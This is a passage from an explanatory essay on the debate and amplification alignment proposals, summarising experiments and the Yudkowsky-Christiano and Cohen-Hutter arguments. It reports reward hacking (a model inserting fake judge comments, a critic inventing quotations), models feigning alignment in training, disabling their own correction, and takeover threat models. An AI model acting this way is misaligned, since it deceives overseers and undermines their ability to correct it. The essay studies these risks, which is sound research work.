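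This argument is plausible, but "less data than the debaters" could still be a lot. Debaters produce their own data by playing, but a person has to spend time on every verdict. Each verdict only records which of two debaters won, so ten thousand verdicts contain at most 10,000 bits, about the storage size of a page of plain text. A reward model with random weights would have to learn from these verdicts how to read English as well as which arguments people accept.

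Even a reward model that matched human verdicts on 95% of typical debates would not be enough, because the debaters train to win and will drift towards the kinds of bad argument it wrongly accepts. Its verdicts therefore have to be compared with people's throughout training, using debates from the latest version of the debaters.

### Whether training would settle down

The hope was that training would reach an equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because neither could win more often by doing anything else. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should reliably get there, and they described a cycle that could prevent it:

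1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and on the way they learn to point out flaws.
2. Once both are honest, they forget how to expose lies.
3. One of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

The second step is plausible because a skill that never affects the result gets no reward. If Alice never lies, Bob's ability to catch lies doesn't change how often he wins. Training then does nothing to preserve that ability, and the network may overwrite it while learning something else.

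One possible remedy is to keep old versions of the debaters as opponents, so that Bob still sometimes meets a liar. The first AlphaGo did this, but later versions worked without it. Irving and colleagues said this isn't guaranteed to work and isn't always necessary.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei were also unsure how debaters would behave near the equilibrium, since no real system plays perfectly. They hoped that imperfect debaters would miss some arguments but still try to be honest, though they acknowledged that this argument was far from solid. The debaters' behavior would depend heavily on the judge's instructions, particularly how much credit to give for a good argument versus finding a flaw.

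### Which parts learn by supervision and which by competition

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they compare the trained parts of the two methods. They divide amplification into an answerer, a questioner and a checker. The answerer is X, and in the October 2018 experiments the human predictor H' acts as both questioner and checker, splitting the question and combining the replies.

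| Job | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Give an answer | Answerer, supervised on the answers that H or H' put together | One debater, trained by competition |
| Raise the points that decide the matter | Questioner, supervised on H's subquestions | The other debater, trained by competition |
| Reach a conclusion | Checker, supervised on H's conclusions | Reward model, supervised on people's verdicts |

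The main difference, shown in the middle row, is that a debater is rewarded for any point that wins, including points people wouldn't have found by themselves. Amplification's questioner learns to ask what a person would ask, so it may miss a question that no person would think of.

This can also make debate much shorter than amplification. Suppose there are 1,000 possible holiday destinations and a person can compare any two. In debate, Alice names one. If a better one exists, Bob names it and wins, so the judge compares just two places. In amplification, H can split the list in half, ask for the best destination in each half, and compare the replies. Each half must then be split in the same way, and it takes about ten levels of splitting to reach single destinations. The advantage disappears if designers also train the questioner by competition, rewarding it for questions that reveal inconsistencies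 in the answerer's replies.

A drawback of competition is that it gives less detailed feedback. Amplification provides a target at every step, while a debate of ten statements ends in one verdict, from which the training algorithm has to infer which statements mattered. Irving and colleagues considered having the judge compare the debaters' statements at each step, with separate agents making them. But this makes judging harder, just as an amateur finds it harder to spot the mistakes in a game of Go than to see who won.

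In theory, both methods can handle the same very large class of problems if the agents play perfectly. Experiments were needed to find out whether training could produce such agents.

### The MNIST experiment

Because language models were too weak, the only machine-learning experiment in the 2018 debate paper used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two players, one honest and one a liar, see an image that the judge can't. They take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has seen four or six, and the judge then decides which digit it is. Neither player can lie about a pixel, but the liar can choose pixels that give a false impression.

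The judge is a neural network that Irving and colleagues trained beforehand on images with correct labels. It received only a few pixels of each image, chosen at random from those that weren't black. The six-pixel judge trained on 30,000 batches of 128 examples, about 3.8 million in total. It reached 59.4% accuracy on random pixels and the four-pixel judge reached 48.2%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits.

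The game had two versions. In one, the judge picked the most likely of all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit. In the other, the liar had to commit to a particular wrong digit before either agent revealed a pixel, and the judge chose between that digit and the true one.

| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar not committed | 59.7% | 74.4% |
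| – honest player first | 51.0% | 67.4% |
| – liar first | 68.4% | 81.5% |
| Debate, liar committed | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| – honest player first | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| – liar first | 86.7% | 90.4% |

The judge was more accurate in every kind of debate than when it saw random pixels, so the honest player's choices helped it more than the liar's choices hurt it. The judge had never trained on pixels chosen to mislead it.

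Having to commit to an answer makes lying much harder. Suppose the digit is a 4. A liar who hasn't committed can make it look like a 9, then switch to a 7 if the honest player reveals a pixel that doesn't fit a 9. Once the liar has committed to 9, the honest player can use every pixel to distinguish a 4 from a 9. Commitment also allows a debate about a complicated question to be short, because each claim rules out most of the arguments the debater could otherwise have made.

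The committed version was still demanding for the honest player, because Irving and colleagues played it with each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. With six pixels, no lie worked on 88.9% of the test images. They averaged three games for each lie, because otherwise a single unlucky game would have been enough for the liar to win. Without the averaging, the figures were 87.7% for six pixels and 83.8% for four.

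The player who moved second had an advantage, especially when the liar hadn't committed to a digit. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was easy to pass off as an 8. This is probably because the rules didn't allow players to reveal black pixels. The honest player could otherwise have disproved an 8 by showing black where an 8 has ink.

### What the MNIST result leaves untested

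This experiment chose the debaters' moves with a tree search instead of training debaters. The search was like AlphaGo Zero's, but had no network to suggest promising moves. Before each move, it played out 10,000 possible continuations and used the judge to evaluate each result. A six-pixel game therefore took 60,000 calls to the judge. With nine lies and three games per lie, each image took about 1.6 million calls for each order of play.

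This was a reasonable way to find out who wins when both sides play well. Irving and colleagues describe it as modelling the limit where the debaters generalise perfectly. But real debaters would have to learn from earlier debates how to argue about a new question, because nobody could consult a human judge 60,000 times during one debate. The experiment doesn't show that a network can learn to play this well from random weights, or that self-play would avoid the feared cycle.

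It also doesn't show debaters choosing to be honest, because the researchers assigned the roles. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, an agent that learned to play optimally would be honest. This is correct, but it assumes that training reaches optimal play. If training falls short of that, lying might still be easier to learn.

The agents had an easier starting point in this game than they would in a debate in English. Any pixel is a legal move and carries some information about the digit, so even a random player gives the judge useful evidence. With two random players, the six-pixel judge would have reached 59.4% accuracy.

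Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a mathematical model. The world consists of features, such as pixels, and each debater reveals N of them. The judge knows how likely every possible world is and updates perfectly on what the debaters reveal. If the answer depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either debater alone can reveal everything relevant.

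If the answer depends on more features than that, a debater may be able to win by stalling. For example, suppose there are three lamps, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number of them are on. Each debater can reveal two features. Alice correctly answers that the number is odd and reveals the state of two lamps. Bob says the chances are fifty-fifty and reveals two irrelevant facts about the room. The judge doesn't know whether the third lamp is on, so the judge also thinks the chances are fifty-fifty, and Bob wins. With one more turn each, Alice could have revealed all three lamps.

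Kovařík and Carey also show that moving second helps in such games, because the second debater can respond to each of the first one's choices. The judge's final belief is always at least as favourable to a debater who goes second as it would be if that debater went first. Their model, like the MNIST search, assumes perfect play, so it doesn't describe what debaters learn in training.

### One pixel of a cat or a dog

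In a second game, people replaced all the trained parts. Two players see a photograph of either a cat or a dog, which the human judge can't see. One player has to lie about which it is. The players argue in ordinary English and can draw rectangles to show the judge where things are, and each may reveal only one pixel during the debate.

Suppose Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob claims the picture shows a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to invent an explanation for why it isn't. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals that pixel.

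A single pixel can be enough to keep both players honest about the whole picture, because they rarely have to reveal it. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he is in effect admitting that she told the truth.

Irving and colleagues built a website for the game and played it informally. They found it extremely difficult to lie when the players were competent, and the honest player usually won. They reported no win rates and left formal experiments for later. They noted that someone could be convinced by this game and still doubt that debate would work for complicated moral questions.

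In both games, the debaters have information that the judge lacks, and they can pass on only a limited amount of it. Debate is meant for supervising agents that reason better than the judge, but in 2018 most AI systems were worse than people at most tasks, so there were few such agents to test. Irving and colleagues therefore used an advantage in information as a substitute for an advantage in reasoning.

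Neither game tests whether a person can follow a chain of reasoning that uses unfamiliar concepts. When two people disagree about a pixel, they can look at it. But if an AI understands economics better than the judge, there may be no single fact it can reveal to settle an argument about economic policy, and the judge may have to follow that kind of reasoning.

### Debaters that learned by self-play

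*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first experiment to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. The two debaters again know more than the judge, this time because they can read a short story that the judge can't. They argue about a multiple-choice question on the story, one defending the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, and they can show the judge quotations. Each makes an opening speech without seeing the other's, then both reply.

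Their debaters did not start from random weights. They were copies of Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model from Meta. Arnesen and colleagues first trained it to imitate transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4. Self-play came after that:

1. The model debates a copy of itself. Each time it's the turn of the side in training, it writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each.
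2. The judge reads every resulting debate and gives its confidence in each side. A speech's reward, r, is the average confidence in its side over the debates that follow from it.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write the better speech of each pair. The method is a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs without a separate reinforcement-learning loop.

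The usual form of this method only considers which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use how much better it was, so they set the target probability of preferring speech 0 to speech 1 at

σ(7(r₀ − r₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, this gives σ(1.4), or about 80%. If they are almost equal, the target is close to 50%, and the model learns little from the pair.

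The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts about earlier debates. This is close to the learned judge proposed in 2018, except that it started from a pretrained language model. The training was needed partly because the model agreed with speakers too often. Before training, it sided with a lone speaker 72% of the time, although the speaker was right only half the time.

The fully trained model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 new questions, even though the reward never used the right answers. For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a "consultant", which argues for one answer with no opponent. With training, the consultant went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half the time, but the judge became no more accurate.

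The debaters had learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The debaters' success also carried over almost perfectly to a different judge, GPT-4o, whereas the consultant's carried over much less. This suggests that the debaters had learned to argue better and that the consultant had partly learned what works on one judge.

However, most of the improvement seems to have come from the judge seeing evidence for both answers, rather than from debaters refuting lies, which the 2018 proposal relies on. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading speeches from two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments. Debates with only an opening speech from each side worked as well as debates with replies. Arnesen and colleagues also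 caution that access to a story may be a poor stand-in for better reasoning.

### Stronger debaters and a judge that doesn't learn

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to "thinks better". In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model provides the reward. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well. In the paper's experiments at Google DeepMind, Alice attempts a hard mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. The judge, a smaller model that isn't updated during training, decides whether her answer is correct.

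One model plays both Alice and Bob, as in the 2018 design. The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Alice can choose any answer, whereas the 2024 debaters had to defend the one they were assigned. The model starts out slightly worse at the problems than the judge but soon overtakes it. The correct answers are available for measuring the results but are not used in the reward.

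When Alice was trained alone against the judge, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to put fake comments from the judge or Bob in her solutions, and was doing so in about 90% of them by the time training was 30% complete.

With Bob in the game, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level as training continued. Without Bob, it peaked at 72.6%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the answers. The difference in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

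The judge did not become more accurate, but it got worse more slowly than it did without Bob. Kenton and colleagues measured this with a correlation between the judge's decisions and the truth, because accuracy can mislead. If Alice is right 75% of the time, a judge that approves everything is also right 75% of the time, even though it can't tell good solutions from bad ones.

They also looked for the instability that worried people in 2018. They matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both improved at first and then leveled off, with no clear cycles. Comparing nearby versions could miss a slow cycle, but Alice's accuracy would probably have dropped if she had gone back to giving bad answers for long.

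The rules may have helped prevent the cycle. Bob's reward depends entirely on the judge rejecting Alice's solution, so he keeps practising criticism even when she is usually right. The same rule gives him a reason to attack correct solutions. In most runs his instructions were to confirm flawless solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, and complained about ambiguous wording when he couldn't find a real mistake.

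Without a word limit, Bob won almost every time by writing very long criticisms, which the judge tended to accept. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge by default, unless the designers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

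Results were worse with a much weaker judge, which could not reason before its verdict and was limited to 50 words. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply, the judge stayed more accurate, and her own accuracy rose almost to its level with the normal judge. This fits the 2018 idea that a longer debate can make up for a weaker judge, although Alice's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

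Evidence conflicts on whether both sides need to learn. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that wasn't trained along with Alice worked no better than having no critic. They also cite work in which optimising the critic added little, but that work selected the best of several outputs instead of training a model.

### People and models as judges

The 2018 plan assumed that a model could do most of the judging in place of people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, give a reason to check that assumption. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were not specially trained to debate and had no information that the judge lacked.

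Human judges chose the correct claim 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. They started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Hearing from a single expert who argued for one side didn't improve their accuracy.

The results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers didn't give the models a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In most settings, debate didn't help the models the way it helped people. Irving and colleagues had suggested combining several judges to counter bias in human judges. Doing so with weighted votes raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but combining judges did not significantly help the models.

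Unlike the reward model proposed in 2018, these models had not trained on human verdicts about debates. Such training might bring their verdicts closer to people's. But a designer who tested debate with human judges and then used a model without this training as the judge could get much worse results than the test suggested.

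## Why a human-level imitator looked far off

Both 2018 proposals needed models that could stand in for people, and nobody had such models. Researchers gave two reasons for this, often without distinguishing them. One was that the methods of 2018 couldn't produce a human-level imitator, a model that does a person's work about as well as the person does. The other was that exact imitation, meaning behaviour that no test could distinguish from the person's, is harder than doing better than the person. Better models could overcome the first obstacle, but the second, if it is real, would remain.

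### Language in 2018

In the debate paper, Irving and colleagues wrote that unrestricted dialogue models "remain far from human performance" and were difficult even to evaluate. There is no formula for a good reply, so it was hard to measure how far behind the models were or whether a change had helped. They therefore described debate in natural language as only a proposal, though they thought narrower kinds of dialogue might be manageable for the machine learning of the time.

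Christiano and colleagues remarked that, on realistic tasks, H' might require a high-quality language model, although it only has to copy how H splits questions and combines answers. If H' needed a better language model, a model that could do all of H's work was further away. Christiano also said, in an exchange with Yudkowsky that MIRI published in May 2018, that inventing new algorithms was far beyond existing machine learning.

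These were expert judgments, and neither paper tested a language model. But they fit a later result from Ought, which trained GPT-2 to split estimation questions into steps and found that the model's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time.

### One day per demonstration

Training an imitator also requires human demonstrations, and people's time is expensive. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano's scheme limited each imitated person to a day of work because month-long examples would be too few for training. If training needed a million demonstrations, one-day demonstrations would take 4,000 years of work, at 250 working days a year. Month-long demonstrations, at about 21 working days each, would take 84,000 years.

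A model trained on one-day demonstrations learns only what a person can show in a day. Yudkowsky gave the example of copies that know arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening, when their time runs out. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. They could follow instructions they didn't understand, as a person can work through a computer program by hand. But then no copy would know what the whole system was doing, so their good intentions wouldn't make the system safe.

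Yudkowsky also understood that the first copies would be less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that a group of such copies, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He thought this was enough, because even people who each had little time would eventually reach good answers to the questions that matter. In his view, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be split into pieces, and he hoped to find simple tasks where they expected different results and run the experiments.

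### Why an exact copy is harder than a better player

Yudkowsky's argument for the second obstacle starts with Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. A program can beat Shusaku just by playing better moves, but to play games that a scholar couldn't tell from his, it also has to reproduce his habits and mistakes. Yudkowsky's other example is a pocket calculator. A person is much smarter than a calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because an imitator needs all the abilities of the thing it imitates.

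Eli, a reader of the exchange, explained that imitating somebody is harder than matching their skill because there are many ways to be as skilled as they are, but perhaps only one way to be indistinguishable from them.

A program can surpass people at a task without being able to imitate them closely. AlphaGo Zero became stronger at Go than any human player, but it was worse at predicting human moves than the network DeepMind had trained to predict them.

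However, the argument doesn't apply to the A[0] in Cotra's summary, which only has to do H's work about as well as H. A good replacement for a personal assistant can have a different writing style and make different mistakes. A human-level imitator can do the job in any way that works well, and the Shusaku example doesn't suggest that such a model must arrive after superhuman ones.

### What exactness was supposed to buy

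Yudkowsky cared about exactness for safety reasons. Suppose a reinforcement learner is rewarded for writing a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. People can easily check that the program solves them by running it, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Because the reward depends only on what people can check, training could produce a program that also has properties they can't check.

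An exact imitation of an honest programmer avoids this problem because it shares the programmer's hidden properties as well as the visible ones. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting idea in the scheme. He said he would be fairly comfortable if someone gave Christiano the keys to the universe, because he expected Christiano to hand them back, and an exact copy would do the same.

He then asked how quickly this protection disappears as the copy gets less exact. His answer depends on the kind of error:

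- If the copy is exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent, and people know that this is the only difference, most of the protection remains.
- If the copy's outputs are merely close to his by some numerical measure, the protection disappears quickly, because a clever adversary can do a lot of harm with small changes.
- If the copy passes the Turing test, so that people can't tell it from a person, there is no protection against any harm that people can't detect.

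### A dangerous system to start the safe procedure

Yudkowsky reasoned that a learner capable of exact imitation would have to be able to learn something equivalent to a whole human brain, and that this ability would make it a superintelligence. If so, other people could build dangerous AI well before anyone could build the imitator. Amplification also couldn't make the imitator safe, because amplification can't start without it. The designers would have to trust an already dangerous system to imitate people faithfully.

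Researchers could accept a cruder imitation from a weaker system, but they would lose some of the protection that an exact imitation provided. Yudkowsky feared that the imitation would have to be so crude that it was no longer intelligent, human or known to have good intentions.

He recalled Christiano's earlier suggestion for getting honest imitation from untrusted learners. The idea was to train a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one is honest. Wherever their predictions of a person's behaviour differ, a real person is asked, and the predictors that did badly are dropped.

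Yudkowsky estimated what this would cost. Suppose the copies in a large group exchange 10¹⁵ messages, and a dishonest predictor wants a chance to corrupt 10⁹ of them. The probability it gives to its fake messages has to come from the real ones, so it gives each real message slightly less than an honest predictor would, by a fraction of

10⁹ / 10¹⁵ = 10⁻⁶.

After n checks against real people, its odds relative to the honest predictor have fallen by a factor of

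(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

A million checks reduce the odds by a factor of only 2.7, and seven million reduce them by about 1,100. With a million predictors in the pool, some could gain a large lead by lucky bets, so Yudkowsky thought it would take 14 million checks. Each check takes a person a day, so that would be 56,000 years of work. He suspected that removing just one bad predictor might take that much work. Running a million predictors would also make the scheme a million times slower.

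Christiano guessed that, under plausible assumptions, a small, fixed number of checks per bad predictor would be enough. But he had become pessimistic, for other reasons, about using large collections of predictors. He thought that needing a million people wouldn't rule out a scheme, but that a millionfold slowdown would, and that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

### Christiano's reply

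Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the Rubik's Cube problem, but he didn't consider it plausible and wasn't relying on it. He planned to use informed oversight, which would let the overseer notice when an action has a harmful purpose, and reliability. Reliability means finding the situations where an agent is especially likely to behave badly, proving that there are none, or understanding the agent's internals well enough to rule them out. He said he would largely accept that he was doomed if somebody convinced him that either approach was impossible.

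With both in place, the imitations could be poor. Christiano expected them to make many mistakes, perhaps too many to be useful, and considered this a separate problem for amplification to deal with. The goal was an agent that could be much less intelligent than a person without becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky still thought that any AI able to imitate people thinking for a day could do things its overseers wouldn't notice.

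In a later discussion, Yudkowsky thought that more computing power wouldn't remove the odd flaws he expected in any network trained on human examples. He pointed to generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by trying to fool a classifier. If Christiano were right, he said, these networks would have become stable and accurate within six months of their invention.

Christiano replied that he wasn't hoping for an exact match. When a model makes ordinary mistakes on new inputs, developers can train it on those inputs and carry on. But they must avoid failures nobody can recover from, such as a model disabling the process meant to correct it. He hoped to train models that stay well clear of such failures, even if this makes them overcautious. This is easier than exact imitation because many different models would qualify, but he admitted that guaranteeing it for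 every input would be tricky.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano expected exact imitation to be available in time, but they disagreed about whether anything less would be safe enough. Yudkowsky concluded that Christiano's scheme couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI unless its designers already had an aligned superintelligence, though he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real but thought most of them would affect any other approach too.

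### People in place of models

If models couldn't yet argue or answer questions like people, researchers could use people instead. Irving and colleagues thought that until language models improved, some aspects of debate would be easier to test with humans as both debaters and judges. Their cat-or-dog game was one such test.

Ought did something similar for amplification, with participants acting as the short-lived copies in Yudkowsky's example. Their slow progress on the music review fits Yudkowsky's expectations better than Christiano's, although the method might succeed with better strategies or many more copies.

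Irving and his co-authors suggested several further experiments:

- Two debaters read a Wikipedia page that the judge can't see, and can reveal only one word of it.
- Experts debate in front of a judge who has much less time, information or training than they do.
- People debate questions on which individuals tend to give biased answers, to find out whether a debate of two or three steps reduces the bias.

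One worry about judges is that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood might win whatever the opponent says. Possible remedies include combining several judges, giving more weight to people who prove better at judging, and changing the instructions. In one earlier study, people scored higher on science tests when the instructions asked about what is known instead of what they believed.

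Human debaters may tell the truth out of habit, so experimenters have to assign someone to lie. A more basic limitation is that people can help test the judge and the rules, but they can't show whether a network would learn to debate or how a debater far more capable than any person would behave.

### Five minutes of conversation

The first obstacle is now much smaller, at least for conversation. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants chatted for five minutes with either a person or a program and then said which it was. They judged GPT-4 to be a person 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and 67% for real people.

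*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that results like this show only that developers can optimise a model for a very simple version of the test, on which people also perform badly. A better version would test reasoning, adaptability and the ability to carry out complex tasks.

A year later, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported a harder version of the test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time, on a split screen, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. To win, a model had to seem more human than a real person. The 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online played 1,023 games that counted.

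| Model | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words, and doesn't know much about the world. That last instruction recalls Yudkowsky's calculator, because GPT-4.5 can state far more facts than a typical undergraduate and has to leave them out to pass for one. Interrogators who judged a witness human because the witness didn't know something were among the most likely to be right.

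GPT-4.5 therefore passed despite being far from the superintelligence that Yudkowsky thought a strong Turing test would require. But he meant a test of all the abilities a person can display in the time allowed, and people display few of them in five minutes of small talk. Half of the games lasted eight messages or fewer, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The most successful interrogators said something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions.

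Longer conversations don't always help people tell humans from language models. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real group discussions from ones that language models had written, and were right 61% of the time. The length of the discussion made no significant difference.

These experiments show that the 2018 description of dialogue models no longer holds for short, casual conversations. They don't show that a model can do a person's work for a day, which is what amplification needs. But Jones and Bergen think such models could take over parts of jobs that require short conversations, and could replace people in other social interactions, from chats with strangers online to conversations with friends, colleagues and romantic partners.

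### Copying one particular person

A model can pass as human by imitating any person at all. Other researchers have tried the harder task of imitating particular people, usually by giving a language model a description of someone and prompting it to answer survey questions as that person would.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) describes agents that Park and co-authors built from self-reports by about 1,000 people, including two-hour interviews. The agents' results look impressive at first. They reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers, an agent with this score matches 68% of them.

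But the agents could do most of this without an interview. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) lists scores of 0.83 for agents built from interviews alone and 0.74 for agents given only demographic information, such as age and sex. On economic games, where people make choices about money, the score fell to 0.66.

Ahn and colleagues explain why such scores can be misleading. They split each answer into two parts:

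answer = average answer to the question + the person's deviation from it

Suppose people's average answer to a question is 60 out of 100, and Maria answers 70. Predicting 60 for everyone misses her answer by only 10 points, even though the prediction uses nothing specific to her. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for every person was more accurate than using a language model's predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

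They then tested whether the models could predict the deviations. The squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations was between 1.8% and 10.8%. Some of the remaining variation is unpredictable, because people don't always give the same answer twice. But in a dataset where people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation in the deviations was stable. Most of that stable variation was specific to one person and one question, like an unusual fondness for jazz. The model recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

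More detailed descriptions helped a little. In one dataset, the squared correlation was 0.1% with no description, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with full records of earlier surveys. A simple statistical model reached 9.0% with the same records, although it could also learn from other people's answers to the question.

Training the models on human answers made them better at imitating a crowd but worse at imitating the individuals in it. In the same dataset, training raised the spread of a model's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, so the simulated people as a group varied almost as much as real ones. But the share of variation that the model got right for each person and question fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

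Other studies found similar results. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulated and real people's answers to a given question correlate about as strongly as height and intelligence. Another study reported a much higher correlation, but it was calculated across each person's answers to different questions, so a model could do well just by predicting which questions tend to get high answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that most models' answers to personality questionnaires stayed close to what people in general would answer. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

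This supports Yudkowsky's claim that exact imitation is harder than it looks. It is a much smaller problem for amplification, since an assistant can be useful without sharing H's taste in music. It matters more if the plan is to copy a particular person because people trust their judgment. A model that gives the average answer to unusual questions will replace that person's judgment with the average person's, however carefully its designers chose whom to copy. Still, a survey record or an interview contains much less information than the demonstrations Christiano had in mind, and a model trained on thousands of days of one person's work might do better.

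### Whether a good imitator would be dangerous

Yudkowsky also claimed that a system able to imitate people well would itself be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter dispute this in a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*. Their basic argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. An imitator that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, so training a model to imitate humans well pushes it away from such behaviour.

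This argument doesn't depend on exact imitation. A model can differ from a person in thousands of small ways and still be very unlikely to take over the world, just as Christiano's models could make ordinary mistakes while avoiding catastrophic ones. For the same reason, the argument doesn't rule out the hidden phone signals in the Rubik's Cube example, which a person could easily overlook.

Most of the counter-arguments suppose that something inside the imitator develops its own goals. Yudkowsky, for example, argues that predicting well requires choosing what to think about, and that these choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. He argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with control over humanity, so the part of the system that makes the choices will try to get that control.

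Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has no reason to believe it can affect the outside world. Its choices have only affected a calculation inside the computer, and that calculation ends as soon as the prediction is made. To plan a takeover, it would need a model of how its choices could change things on Earth, but it has never observed them doing so. A model in which its choices affect only the calculation is much simpler and fits everything it has observed.

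Yudkowsky also argues that a system able to simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to make plans, and could use it for other ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that making a plan isn't the same as carrying it out. If the system works out which emails a person would send to get a computer built, nothing gets built unless somebody sends them, and the system needs the plan only to predict what the person will do next.

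Cohen and Hutter also consider a hidden agent that imitates people faithfully during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goals once the system is in use. They argue that during training the agent's only useful contribution is to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating, which doesn't require an agent. Training would therefore tend to gradually remove the agent and use its share of the network to improve the predictions. They acknowledge that this reply depends on how the network is built and isn't conclusive.

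Yudkowsky's calculation about dishonest predictors shows why so much depends on these replies. If a model gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a million, its predictions of what people really do get worse by only about one part in a million, so training barely penalizes it. The pressure to imitate people well, which Cohen and Hutter's basic argument relies on, is therefore very weak against rare disasters. Their case is strong only if nothing in the system would produce such behaviour to begin with. They give good reasons to doubt the mechanisms proposed so far, but those reasons can't rule out one that nobody has thought of.

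Their conclusion also applies only to imitators. They think agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible pose a serious extinction risk, and they want regulators to restrict such agents. X is an imitator if it learns by copying the group's answers, but not if it learns by maximising the group's scores. In the second case, the further ahead its rewards make it plan, the closer it comes to the agents they fear.

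## Which components a pretrained model replaced

The first well-known pretrained Transformers came out around the same time as the two proposals. OpenAI released GPT in June 2018, a month after it announced debate, and Google released BERT in October, the month of the amplification paper. Both learned from large amounts of unlabelled text, GPT by predicting the next word and BERT by filling in missing words. Researchers could then fine-tune them, that is, train them further on a smaller dataset for a particular task.

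Pretraining was available in 2018, and one of the people behind amplification had already tried to use a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) cites examples of fine-tuning pretrained models going back to 2015, and notes that this often works substantially better than training on the labelled data from scratch.

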